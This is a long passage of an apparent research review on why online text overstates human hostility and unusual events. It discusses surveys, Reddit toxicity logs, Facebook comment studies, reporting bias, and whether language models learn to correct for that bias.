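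### Where people meet immoral acts

Surveys about a whole month depend heavily on memory. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, reduced this problem by asking people about only the past hour. They recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and sent signals to their smartphones at five random times a day for three days. After each signal, participants reported whether they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act in that hour.

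Hofmann and colleagues collected 13,240 reports. Of these, 15.3% described a moral act and 13.6% an immoral one, while most described neither. But people were more than twice as likely to learn about an immoral act as a moral one through gossip and other indirect channels, which suggests that news of bad conduct spreads further than news of good conduct even before any platform ranks it.

In a reanalysis of these data, Crockett (2017) found that immoral acts provoked stronger outrage when people encountered them online than in person or through traditional media. This need not mean that the internet makes people angrier, or contradict Bor and Petersen, because the acts were not the same. Crockett points out that platforms promote content that people are likely to share, and that people are more likely to share content that outrages them. People may therefore see far worse acts online than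 in an ordinary office or kitchen. Someone who reacts with equal anger to equally bad acts in both places could still feel angrier online.

That would be a third way for online text to become hostile, alongside disinhibition and a hostile minority. A calm woman who rarely sees cruelty in her own town may write furious posts about cruelty elsewhere. Her posts would reflect her real reaction to those events, but a reader who took them as a record of her typical day would think her life was much angrier than it is. However, the data on outrage measure feelings, so they don't show how often people like her post anything.

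The study by Hofmann and colleagues also gives a reason to distrust what people say about themselves. According to *Wired*'s report on it, *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), participants reported about three good deeds of their own for every bad one. Jesse Graham, a psychologist quoted in *Pacific Standard*, summed up moral life in the study as noting one's own good deeds and gossiping about other people's bad ones. People can't all be so much better than those they gossip about, though they may really do more good than harm. Bollich et al. (2015) go further and call self-reports an inadequate substitute for measuring moral behavior.

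### What authors felt and what readers inferred

Even an accurate record of what people write can give a wrong idea of what they feel. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*. They used software to find new tweets about contentious American politics, some full of outrage and some not. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, they messaged the writer to ask how outraged and happy they had felt while writing it. Other people, all Democrats or Republicans, then read the tweets without the writers' names and guessed their answers.

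In the first study, with 133 authors and 110 readers, the readers overestimated the authors' outrage by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 200 authors and 190 readers, the gap was 0.58, and it was 0.62 when 350 new readers judged the same tweets. Readers did not overestimate happiness, so they weren't exaggerating every emotion. People who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

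The 0.6-point gap is consistent but modest, at about a tenth of the scale. To test the effect of reading many such tweets together, Brady and colleagues built two artificial newsfeeds from tweets whose writers had reported the same amount of outrage. One feed contained tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated, and the other contained tweets they had judged more accurately. People who saw the first feed rated the outrage of the whole network at 5.82, compared with 3.53 for the second.

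Most of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the tweets, since earlier readers had found those in the first feed more outraged. The more informative comparison is within the first feed. Readers had rated its tweets at 5.30 on average when they saw them one at a time, so the group seemed angrier than its members did. Brady and colleagues think people gave more weight to the most intense tweets. In a further experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the first feed also thought its users disliked their political opponents more. They put the network's feelings towards the other party at 15.6 on a thermometer scale, where low numbers mean dislike, compared with 48.2 among people who saw the second feed.

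Brady and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict Bor and Petersen, who found no special bias in how people perceive online messages, because the two teams asked different questions. Bor and Petersen compared reactions to the same words in online and offline settings, while Brady and colleagues compared readers with authors. Since Brady and colleagues had no offline group, people might overestimate anger just as much in person.

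Brady and colleagues could not fully determine whether readers saw anger that wasn't in the words or authors wrote more angrily than they felt, perhaps because angry posts win approval. The researchers favor the first explanation, because a reader's use of social media predicted the gap and an author's history of likes and shares did not. Authors might also have understated their anger when a stranger from Yale asked about it.

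The answer matters for language models because they train on people's words and have no access to their feelings. If authors exaggerate their anger, the text makes them look angrier than they are and a model could learn that error, but the text may be accurate if readers are overestimating the anger.

### Where the surveys and the experiments disagree

These surveys and the experiments on disinhibition disagree less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues showed that a bad mood and a nasty thread make trolling more likely, but they compared one online discussion with another. A bad mood could make people just as hostile in person. Bor and Petersen accept that situations affect when people lose their tempers, but deny that online situations are worse on average. Cheng and colleagues' experiment could not test that claim because it had no face-to-face group.

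Several experiments that compared typed arguments with face-to-face ones found more flaming in text, which is harder to reconcile with the surveys. The results may differ because an experiment changes one or two features of a conversation, while a survey covers every difference between the two settings. Bor and Petersen suggest, for example, that the speed of online discussion might increase hostility while its publicity reduces it. An experiment on private chats between strangers would miss the effect of publicity. People also choose whom they talk to outside the laboratory. In the surveys, they talked about politics with strangers more online than offline, and with every other group more offline than online.

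The other possibility is that the surveys are wrong. Bor and Petersen recognize that people understate their own hostility, but argue that the comparison still holds if people understate it equally online and offline. The researchers checked one possible source of unequal bias, a belief that hostility is more acceptable online. People found hostile comments slightly less inappropriate online, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but those who saw a larger difference did not report more online hostility.

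Suler's theory suggests another source of error, which they did not test. People who can't see the hurt they cause online may not know they caused any. Someone who insults a colleague in person sees the reaction and remembers it, but may forget typing the same insult online. Such people would honestly report being equally hostile in both settings even if they were worse online, and neither the check on social norms nor a dice game that tests for honesty would detect the mistake.

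Bor and Petersen compared self-reports with behavior, but only online. They asked 1,923 people about their past hostility and had them write a comment on a Facebook post. Those who admitted to more hostility wrote more hostile comments, by about 0.3 standard deviations. In separate research on Twitter users, answers to the same questionnaire correlated at 0.30 with their tweets' toxicity scores from Perspective. These modest links show that people's answers partly reflect how hostile they are. They don't show whether people understate their online and offline hostility by the same amount, because nobody recorded the participants' offline arguments. Bor and Petersen call for behavioral data from offline discussions.

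The surveys are therefore much better evidence about who is hostile than about how much hostility the internet adds. Forgetting might hide a moderate rise in the average, but it is unlikely to create correlations above 0.8 in four samples or the same link in 30 countries. People who are gentle offline do not seem to commonly become hostile when they discuss politics online.

However, the surveys asked about hostility only in political discussion, and the Danish and third American surveys excluded people who neither followed nor took part in it. Many people get somewhat heated when they argue about politics face to face, so they may have little restraint to lose online. A customer who would never shout at a waiter might still write a savage restaurant review, and none of these surveys asked about that kind of behavior. Bor and Petersen also leave open the possibility that particular platforms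 or situations make people behave worse, even if the internet as a whole does not.

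## Platform logs on who writes the text

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Platform logs instead store every comment with the name of the account that posted it, so researchers can count how much each account wrote and how much of it was hostile. But logs don't record offline life, and one person may run several accounts.

### How unevenly people post

In most online communities, a small share of users writes most of the text. *Census of Twitter users*, which describes South Korea's Twitter network, reports that the most active 10% of users posted 80% of the content and the most active 20% posted 92%. More than half of the users contributed almost nothing.

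Posting was even more concentrated in four online health communities. According to *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, the most active 1% of members wrote 73.6% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7%, and the remaining 90% wrote 1.7%. An average member of the top group therefore wrote about 3,900 times as much as an average member of the bottom group. Posting can be more even in small groups whose members share a problem. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group of 774 people, 59.7% of whom took part in the main discussions, but the ten people who started the most discussions still wrote 35% of the comments. Heavy posting is not in itself a bad sign, since people who spend a lot of time advising other patients are unlikely to be hostile.

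A small share of users also produces most political posts. Birchtree's *It's just a slice* quotes an article in which the psychologist Jay Van Bavel says that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) says that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. At 97%, the busiest tenth would write about 290 times as much per person as everyone else; at 90%, they would write about 80 times as much. Both pages restate earlier research, so they don't show whether posting has become more concentrated recently.

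### Toxic accounts on Reddit

To find out whether heavy posters are also hostile, researchers need to score comments for hostility and link them to accounts. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) did this in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, starting with 2.2 billion comments posted from January 2020 to June 2021. They kept only comments in English, and only those of 15 to 300 characters, because toxicity classifiers work badly on very short and very long text. They also dropped forums (subreddits) marked as adult, where the classifiers mislabeled consensual sexual talk as abuse. This left about 1.7 billion comments from nearly 30 million accounts.

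The classifier was Perspective, which offers several scores besides the general one for toxicity. Kumar and colleagues tested these scores on 16,000 Reddit comments, each rated by five people. With a cut-off of 0.9, the general score had a precision of 0.51, so raters agreed with only about half of its toxic labels. A stricter score, for severe toxicity, had a precision of 0.75, so the researchers used it.

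The stricter score misses most toxic comments. Kumar and colleagues report that its F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of toxic comments a classifier catches), is 0.02. With a precision of 0.75, that implies a recall of about 1%. They deliberately chose precision over recall, and they warn that their method underestimates the total volume of toxic comments.

In *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023) called an account abusive if it posted even one comment with a toxicity score above 0.9 in 18 months, and 929,000 accounts did. Those accounts had posted only 1.7 million such comments, too few for some of the planned analyses, so the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.8 for these accounts alone. This brought the number of toxic comments to 14 million. Two raters had checked samples of 200 comments and judged 72% of the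 flagged accounts' comments above 0.8 to be toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts. The raters agreed closely.

The flagged accounts made up 3.1% of all accounts and wrote 33.3% of all comments, while toxic comments were 0.8% of the total. The 33.3% is their share of everything on Reddit, not of the toxic comments. Their share of the toxic comments is 100%, but only because the researchers didn't count toxic comments from anyone else. The Reddit figures can't test TechSpot's claim that the vast majority of toxic content comes from a small percentage of highly active users, because the definition of a flagged account guarantees that result.

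In the same data, the flagged accounts posted about 600 comments each, compared with 39 for the other accounts, or 15.6 times as many. Only about 2.4% of the flagged accounts' comments were toxic by this measure (0.8% divided by 33.3%). Kumar and colleagues report 2.9%, but their totals, 14 million out of 559 million, give 2.5%.

### Why heavy posters get caught

The 15.6-fold difference partly follows from the definition, because people who post more have more chances to score above 0.9 at least once. About one comment in a thousand did. If every comment had that same chance, whoever wrote it, an account with 39 comments would have about a 4% chance of posting at least one such comment, and an account with 600 comments about a 45% chance. Heavy posters would then be overrepresented in the flagged group even if they were no ruder than anyone else.

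When Kumar and colleagues required two comments above 0.9 instead of one, the number of flagged accounts fell from 931,000 to 332,000, so nearly two thirds of the accounts had been flagged for a single comment. At the precision the raters measured, roughly a fifth of those comments would be false alarms.

Kumar and colleagues also sorted about half of the flagged accounts into three groups by how often they were toxic and in how many forums.

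| Group | Share of sorted accounts | Median number of comments | Median share of comments that were toxic | Share of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional abusers | 71.7% | 521 | 2.4% | about 70% |
| Moderate abusers | 24.1% | 144 | 7.2% | 26% |
| Serial abusers | 4.3% | 25 | 18% | 3.1% |

The accounts with the highest share of toxic comments wrote the least. This is partly arithmetic, since one toxic comment is 4% of the output of someone who has posted 25 times. But the last column shows that most of the abuse came from regular members who were civil nearly all the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few full-time trolls produce most of it.

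Even these members were selective about where they were toxic. The median flagged account commented in 27 subreddits and posted toxic comments in 13% of them. When a toxic comment was a reply, the writer and the target had usually never interacted before. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a thread's tone helps predict who will troll in it, though quarrelsome people may also choose quarrelsome forums.

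Some of the accounts may not have belonged to distinct people. Kumar and colleagues couldn't detect people who kept a second account for abuse. Such accounts would make the hostile group look larger than it is and hide that the same person also writes politely. Software also wrote some of the insults, since one of the four spikes in toxicity during the study came from an automated campaign against a bot that encouraged kinder language.

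### What a corpus counts and what a census counts

Because a model learns from text, an author's influence on it grows with every comment, whereas a census would count each author once. In the Reddit data, flagged accounts made up 3.1% of accounts but wrote 33.3% of comments. Of all comments, 0.8% were themselves toxic.

A model trained on these comments is in the second position, so in Kang and colleagues' formula for dialogue, people who have been severely toxic at least once get nearly 11 times the weight their numbers alone would give them. Nearly all of this extra weight falls on their ordinary comments, so the model learns their interests, opinions and jokes along with a much smaller amount of abuse.

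To see when this changes the overall tone, let *n* be the number of comments an account has posted and *r* the share of them that are toxic. The average of *r* over accounts is what a census would find. The toxic share of all the text weights each account by *n*, and the difference between the two is

toxic share of the text − average over accounts = Cov(*n*, *r*) / *n̄*

where *n̄* is the average number of comments and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if heavy posters are more toxic per comment than light posters. Suppose that nine people post one comment each and a tenth posts 91. If all ten are rude 1% of the time, the text is 1% rude and represents them fairly. If only the tenth is ever rude, in 10% of his comments, the average person is still rude 1% of the time, but 9.1% of the text is rude. A rude person who rarely posts would tip the balance the other way.

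Kumar and colleagues don't publish this covariance, but their figures put rough limits on it. If every flagged account were toxic in 2.4% of its comments and no other account ever was, the average over accounts would be 0.07%. The 0.8% found in the text is about eleven times that. The less active flagged accounts were more toxic, and adjusting for this using the medians in the table lowers the ratio to about six. The true ratio must be lower still, because other accounts also posted toxic comments that the researchers didn't count. If all accounts were equally toxic, the ratio would be one.

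The researchers report almost no correlation between how much people post and toxic behavior (r = 0.01). They don't say whether they measured toxic behavior as a rate or a count, but it was presumably a rate, since the number of toxic comments would almost certainly rise with the total. This suggests that heavy posters aren't generally more toxic. But it doesn't bring the ratio down to one, because when a few accounts write thousands of comments each, even a tiny correlation can noticeably change the text.

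More recent work on other platforms has looked at both posts and users. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) used a different classifier, Detoxify, and found that only a small fraction of posts were worryingly toxic, with the same pattern after averaging each user's posts. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) compared conservative discussion on Reddit and Truth Social and found that most users on both had low average toxicity, with a tail of much more toxic users. Neither result suggests that typical users are hostile, even in political forums.

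The average subreddit in Kumar and colleagues' data had a toxic share of 2.4%, three times the share for Reddit as a whole, because the large forums were milder than many small ones. A sample that weights every forum equally would therefore contain a larger share of toxic text than one that weights every comment equally.

These calculations all count comments, but a model learns from tokens. The filter removed every comment longer than 300 characters, and one long comment can contain as many tokens as a dozen short insults. If toxic comments tend to be short, their share of the tokens is below 0.8%.

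### How small the toxic minority is

The figure of 3.1% depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) went back to the Reddit data and counted the accounts that had posted at least one comment above each of five cut-offs. The last column below comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose raters checked comments from accounts that had never scored above 0.9.

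| Cut-off for severe toxicity | Accounts with at least one comment above it | Share of such comments that raters judged toxic, for accounts never above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | none to check |
| 0.8 | 13.9% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 29.4% | not checked |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 19% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the share of accounts flagged as toxic from a tiny minority to a third, but it also adds many false alarms. Most of the accounts flagged only at the looser cut-offs may have done no more than swear, for example at a video game. If each of these accounts had posted a single comment above 0.5, and 19% of those comments were really toxic, about 9% of all accounts would be toxic. The share would be higher if many had posted several such comments, or if the classifier missed as many toxic comments as its low recall suggests.

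The "3% of users are toxic" figure therefore counts only people whose worst posts met the software's strict cut-off. The share of accounts that have ever posted something most readers would call toxic is probably several times larger, though still a minority at every cut-off that Lee and colleagues tried. Light posters also lower the figure. An account that posted three times in 18 months has had little opportunity to be rude, but it still counts as one polite user.

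The choice of cut-off matters less for the amount of toxic text. At a cut-off of 0.5, the flagged accounts' comments that scored above it made up 3.9% of the total, up from 0.8%, and the raters judged only 56% of them toxic. Rude comments were a small part of Reddit at either cut-off, but more people wrote them than the usual summary implies.

### What readers assume

In three studies with 1,090 Americans, Lee and colleagues tested whether the public realizes how few accounts the strict measure identifies. In the first, 295 people read how the Reddit researchers had identified toxic comments, then guessed what share of accounts had posted one. The average guess was 38.1%, but the actual share was 3.1%. They also guessed how much of all Reddit content, toxic or not, came from those accounts. The average guess was again 38.1%, close to the actual 33.3%.

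From this, Lee and colleagues suggest that people may encounter about as much toxic content as they expect but attribute it to far too many users. The data don't quite support the claim about the amount of toxic content, because the 33.3% includes everything that the flagged accounts wrote. The toxic part was only 0.8% of Reddit content, and participants didn't estimate that share. Participants may also have been right about how much the flagged accounts wrote by accident. Someone who thinks that 38% of accounts are toxic, and assumes that toxic accounts post about as much as others, will estimate that they write 38% of the content without knowing how much they post.

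The finding that people overestimate how many accounts post toxic comments is better established. Participants might have had a looser idea of toxicity than the classifier, so the second study asked 185 people to identify which of 20 real comments it had marked as severely toxic. They did this well and without bias in either direction. They still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted such comments, and all but eight of them overestimated. Across the three studies, the average guess was 41%. That is too high even by the loosest cut-off in the table, though by 8 percentage points instead of 38.

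Time online doesn't seem to cause the mistake, since people who spent more time on Reddit or social media were no more or less accurate. Lee and colleagues note that people overestimate many kinds of small groups because they hedge their guesses towards the middle. The researchers didn't ask about harmless online behavior or offline rudeness, so participants might have been just as wrong about, for example, the share of people who post recipes.

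In the third study, 611 people either learned the true figures or read about the history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures felt more positive (β = 0.59) and saw somewhat less moral decline in the United States (β = −0.23). But they were no less cynical and no more trusting of human nature in general. Any pleasant surprise might have improved their mood more than reading about Reddit's history would, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction itself was responsible.

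A language model trained only on the text of comments gets less information than these readers about who wrote them, because the usernames are missing. The text alone doesn't show whether a thousand insults came from one account or a thousand.

### People who comment and people who don't

Researchers can use Reddit's logs to compare people who post a lot with people who post a little, but the logs can't show how silent users would write if they joined in. Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021) studied this question on Facebook in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*. They collected 6.5 million comments on 11,305 Facebook posts by 33 news organizations in October 2018. A few weeks later, the polling company YouGov showed some of the same posts to a nationally representative sample of 2,200 Americans and asked them to write comments. People who said they wouldn't normally comment had to write what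 they would say if they did.

The real Facebook comments had an average Perspective score of 0.330, 77% higher than the sample's average of 0.186. Kim and colleagues conclude that social media greatly exaggerates people's hostility towards one another. The difference remained when they dropped comments of one or two words, and when they analysed separately the articles about the midterm elections and Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court.

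They attribute the gap to self-selection, and they do show that commenters are unusual. In three national surveys, people who often commented on politics online were more interested in politics, by 12 to 24 percentage points, were more often strong partisans, and disliked the other party more. Similarly, in Bor and Petersen's surveys, people with a strong desire for status were both more hostile and more talkative about politics.

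However, this kind of self-selection explains only a little of the gap. In the survey, people who commented on Facebook about once a day wrote comments that were only slightly more toxic than those of people who never commented on politics there. Even people who said they commented on Facebook wrote less toxic comments in the survey than those found on Facebook itself. If commenters' personalities were the main cause, their survey comments should have looked much more like real Facebook comments.

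At least two other things could explain the gap. People comment on only some of the articles they see, and may be most likely to comment when an article makes them angry. Kim and colleagues found a bigger difference between participants who said they would comment on the post in front of them and participants who said they wouldn't. Comments would then be selected by moment as well as by person, and a calm person's public comments would mostly show how she writes when she is angry. Respondents also wrote in a different setting, for a polling company and with no opponent to answer back, so they may have been more polite than usual.

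The comparison also mixes two ways of counting. Each survey respondent supplied up to three comments, so everyone had similar weight, whereas a Facebook user who commented 50 times counted 50 times. The 77% therefore partly reflects the difference between counting people and counting comments. It compares average scores, so it doesn't measure the share of comments that were hostile.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether hostility spreads. They randomly chose whether respondents saw the two most-liked real comments beneath each post. Civil comments made no significant difference, but the most toxic ones raised the average toxicity of what respondents wrote from 0.21 to 0.33, about half a standard deviation. The toxic comments did not change how willing respondents were to comment. Cheng and colleagues had found a similar effect with paid participants and one article, and this experiment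 extends it to a national sample and many topics.

Toxic text is harder to attribute to a few people because insults provoke more insults. A man who opens a thread with an insult may draw ten more from people who would otherwise have been polite. The log would show that he wrote only one of the eleven toxic comments, although he provoked the other ten.

The most-liked comments tend to be fairly rude. On Facebook, likes increased with toxicity up to a score of about 0.53, at the 80th percentile, and then fell. This preference affects which comments people see, and it could also affect training data, because some developers have used Reddit votes to choose text.

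### The funhouse mirror

*Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024) reviews this kind of evidence. Sherwood News' *The online "funhouse mirror" distorting everyone's reality* summarizes the review as showing that a small, vocal minority distorts people's view of what is normal online. In a PBS interview, Yang, Young and Vela's *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*, Van Bavel explained that people with extreme political views post by far the most, partly from passion and partly to persuade. Other users see one extreme post after another and conclude that the average person thinks that way. Psychologists call this false polarization, the belief that society is more divided than it is.

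Findings about particular kinds of harm support the idea of a small, busy minority. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Srijan Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in which 1% of Reddit communities accounted for 74% of the conflicts on the site. That figure counts communities, which can have many members, so it doesn't show that 1% of people caused the conflicts. Lee and colleagues also cite Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), who found that 8.5% of the Facebook users they studied had shared any false news, and fewer than 0.5% had shared ten or more false articles. Participants in Lee and colleagues' first study estimated the share of these "supersharers" at 36.5%.

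Unlike toxicity, false news spreads largely through repetition. According to *The voice of few, the opinions of many*, 14% of the accounts that spread false news about COVID-19 on Twitter created content, while the other 86% mainly repeated it. A false story can appear thousands of times in almost the same words, whereas an insult usually appears once, in the thread where someone wrote it. Unless developers removed the duplicates, the story would have thousands of times the weight of a single post in a training corpus.

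The review's evidence is strongest for political opinion, where committed partisans write most of the text. Some of the evidence that they also make the text more hostile comes from Mamakos and Finkel (2023), who analyzed hundreds of millions of comments by 6.3 million Reddit users. PsyPost's *Politically engaged Redditors tend to be more toxic even in non-political subreddits* reports that people who took part in partisan forums were also more toxic elsewhere, including in non-political discussions. This is a correlation, but it suggests that hostility depends partly on the person and isn't only a reaction to political argument. Kumar and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since the most toxic accounts in their study posted least. Both findings could be true if partisans are somewhat ruder than average and write a lot, while the most toxic users soon lose interest or get banned.

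Much of the distortion Van Bavel describes happens after people post, so a crawler that collects each comment once would pick up only the imbalance in who writes. Van Bavel suggests that readers unfollow the most partisan accounts. In an experiment he described to Yang and colleagues, people who were paid to do this on X felt less hostile to the other party for up to 11 months. A developer who kept usernames could similarly limit how much text the corpus takes from each account. The corpus would then represent the people who post more evenly, but it would still contain nothing from people who never post.

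## What people leave out of their records, and what they improve

A developer who took the same amount of text from every account would still miss most of what those people did, because people write about only a small part of their lives. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) showed in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that this part is far from random, so the record is unrepresentative as well as incomplete. They searched a Google collection of phrases from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

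Taken literally, these counts would mean that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. The counts are rough because each covers only one form of a verb, but better counting still wouldn't show how often people do these things. Even where the counts put actions in the right order, the proportions are far off. "Laughed" appeared 3.9 million times, only 1.4 times as often as "murdered".

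The bias can also favor good news. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Text therefore makes people look both more successful at racing and more violent than they are.

### Mentions per event

For most of their examples, Gordon and Van Durme rely on common knowledge about how often things really happen. They give actual rates only for crashes, using American figures for 2006. The last column below shows the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

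| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

By this measure, a plane crash produced about 18,000 times as much text as a car crash. The exact ratio is unreliable because the web text also covers fiction and crashes in other years and countries. Plane crashes also deserve more attention because they can kill hundreds of people. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

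The same arithmetic applies to any two kinds of event, A and B:

mentions of A / mentions of B = (number of A / number of B) × (mentions per A / mentions per B)

A corpus shows only how often people record one kind of event compared with another. To work out how common the events really are, researchers also need to know how likely people are to record each kind, and they can't learn that without counting the events some other way. Governments count car crashes, for example, but no agency counts apologies or lifts given to neighbors.

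Hofmann and colleagues' smartphone surveys come closest to such a count for everyday conduct. They found that news of bad acts spreads further than news of good ones. This is an example of reporting bias, although it concerns what people heard about, not what they posted.

### Why ordinary conduct goes unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that people say as much as their listeners need and no more. People don't mention that a man has two legs, because listeners assume it. The second is that people talk about what interests them. A report on a forest fire will cover the houses it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed.

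These reasons can conflict. A scratch on someone's arm may be unusual, but it is too trivial to mention. Brown hair is ordinary, yet people mention it more often than red hair because they care what others look like. They still mention red hair far out of proportion to how common it is.

On this account, people don't write about courtesy where they expect it. A diner might describe a waiter's insult but would have no reason to mention ordinary politeness. By the same reasoning, people don't write about cruelty where they expect it. Soldiers in a barracks where bullying is routine might not think it worth mentioning, so their letters home would make the place look kinder than it is. Grice's maxim therefore implies that text will exaggerate whatever is unexpected, which is hostility only where most people behave well.

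Writers do reveal what they consider normal, often by complaining that it didn't happen. Gordon and Van Durme's example is "I hadn't slept in days", which implies that people usually sleep every day. Similarly, a furious post about a guest who never said thank you is evidence that guests usually do. A classifier would score the post as hostile, but a model that learned its implication would form a more accurate view of guests. Researchers can test whether models learn such implications.

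### Whether models correct for the bias

The early results were discouraging, with three language models further from reality than raw phrase counts from the web. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used American statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things over a lifetime, then had the models complete phrases such as "The person is". They compared the answers with reality using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another, where 0 is a perfect match. The web counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77.

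The models did better than the counts on some frequent acts, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated rare ones such as dying. BERT's most likely completion of "The person is" was "killed", at 7.5%. The prompt may be part of the reason, since people seldom write "the person" about someone they know, and the phrase is typical of police reports. But dramatic completions also appeared with other prompts. When the researchers asked GPT-2 what happened after a man turned on a faucet, one of its continuations had his blood spraying everywhere.

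Larger models did much better on a simpler question, the typical colors of objects. "Green banana" is more common in Google's collection of scanned books than "yellow banana", because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik and colleagues, 2021) examined whether models inherit this bias, and found that small models named typical colors no better than phrase counts did. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

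For objects with one typical color, such as carrots, choosing the color that most often precedes the object's name in books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. Given five worked examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 was right 19.7% of the time and the largest 82.3%. Google's largest PaLM model scored 80.8% with the examples but only 53.0% without them, so it seems to have learned information that its answers didn't always reflect. The largest models' answers also matched people's judgments more closely than they matched the phrase counts.

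This is good evidence that a model can learn a fact that text usually leaves out, but it doesn't show how. Liu and colleagues point out that some longer passage may state the typical color, in which case the large models just remembered more. People who depend on words face the same difficulty. Kauf and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, cite research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colors of animals match the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

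Tests of how well models judge the likelihood of events have given mixed results. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that models reliably distinguished probable events from improbable ones. But *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that they often couldn't tell unlikely events from impossible ones when the impossible event was described in words that go together. So some of their apparent knowledge of the world may be knowledge of which words tend to occur together.

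### Where more text doesn't help

Omissions are easier to check in image captions, because researchers can compare each caption with its picture. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions used to train models to connect images with words. Someone posting a photograph of a crowd rarely says how many people are in it, and has no reason to list what is absent. The researchers estimate that in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, only 0.1% of captions describe where things are in relation to each other, and another 0.1% mention what isn't there.

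They then tested 32 versions of the open model OpenCLIP, trained with different amounts of data and computing power. More of these slowly improved counting but did little or nothing for spatial relations, negation and the order of events. Captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that speakers of many languages omit the same things. Commercial models did far better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations, but only 64.7% on negation, where people scored 100%. The commercial models tested date from about 2024, so these scores don't show how well the best current ones perform.

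Asking people to mention what a picture lacked raised the number of captions that did so from 2 in 100, under ordinary instructions, to 52. People had left the information out because nobody had asked for it, and they may leave out much ordinary kindness for the same reason. Researchers ask about kindness directly in diary studies and surveys like Hofmann's, which could fill some of the gaps that posts leave.

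Recent models also make errors that would be unlikely if reporting bias had taught them to expect the unusual. *CounterCount* (2026) tested models on images that showed an unusual number of some feature. People counted correctly 97.5% of the time, but the models often gave the usual number, which accounted for 77% of their errors.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that 12 language models often overlooked requirements too obvious to state, such as the need to bring the car to a car wash. But the models could often supply the missing fact when the researchers removed the distracting task, so the problem was mostly that they didn't use what they knew.

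*Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) compares daily routines simulated by models with records of how people spend their time. Without those records, the models simulated a group with regular working hours as spending much of the day on bodily needs and doing almost no work. The researchers attribute this to the way the simulated people reasoned from their needs. If the models had been copying how often activities appear in text, they would probably have simulated more dramatic events and fewer meals.

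None of these tests covered how often people apologize or return a favor. The results on color don't settle that question, because children's books and encyclopedias include the fact that bananas are yellow, but few books include how often neighbors make up after a quarrel.

### Speech that leaves no text

Most language never becomes text. *Sliding Into Silence?* (Pfeifer and Mehl, 2026) used short recordings of people's daily lives to estimate how much they talk. In the University of Arizona's *Are we talking less?*, Mehl puts the average at about 12,700 spoken words a day, based on 22 studies of some 2,200 people between 2005 and 2019. The estimated daily average fell by 338 words each year.

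The ordinary accounts in Kumar and colleagues' Reddit data posted an average of 39 comments of up to 300 characters in 18 months. That is at most about 2,000 words, less than a fifth of what the average person says in a day. The count leaves out longer comments and everything those people wrote elsewhere, but even fifty times as much writing would equal only about eight days of talk.

People also talk mostly to those they know. In *Real-Life Language Use Across Different Interlocutors*, researchers coded 6,147 recordings of about 100 adults. On average, 56.9% of a participant's conversations were with a husband or wife, 11.1% were with friends and 1.5% were with strangers. Another 23.2% were with groups, which usually included the spouse. The figures would differ for single people, and the researchers set aside 121 recordings of talk with people they couldn't identify. Still, these conversations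 differ sharply from toxic replies on Reddit, whose writers had usually never dealt with their targets before.

Speech may also be less moralistic than political posts. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* analyzed recordings of 542 Americans and found little talk about morality. Some participants were cancer patients and their partners, and others had signed up for a meditation course, so they weren't a cross-section of the country. But if most people seldom discuss right and wrong aloud, a corpus full of political argument will make them seem far more preoccupied with morality than they are.

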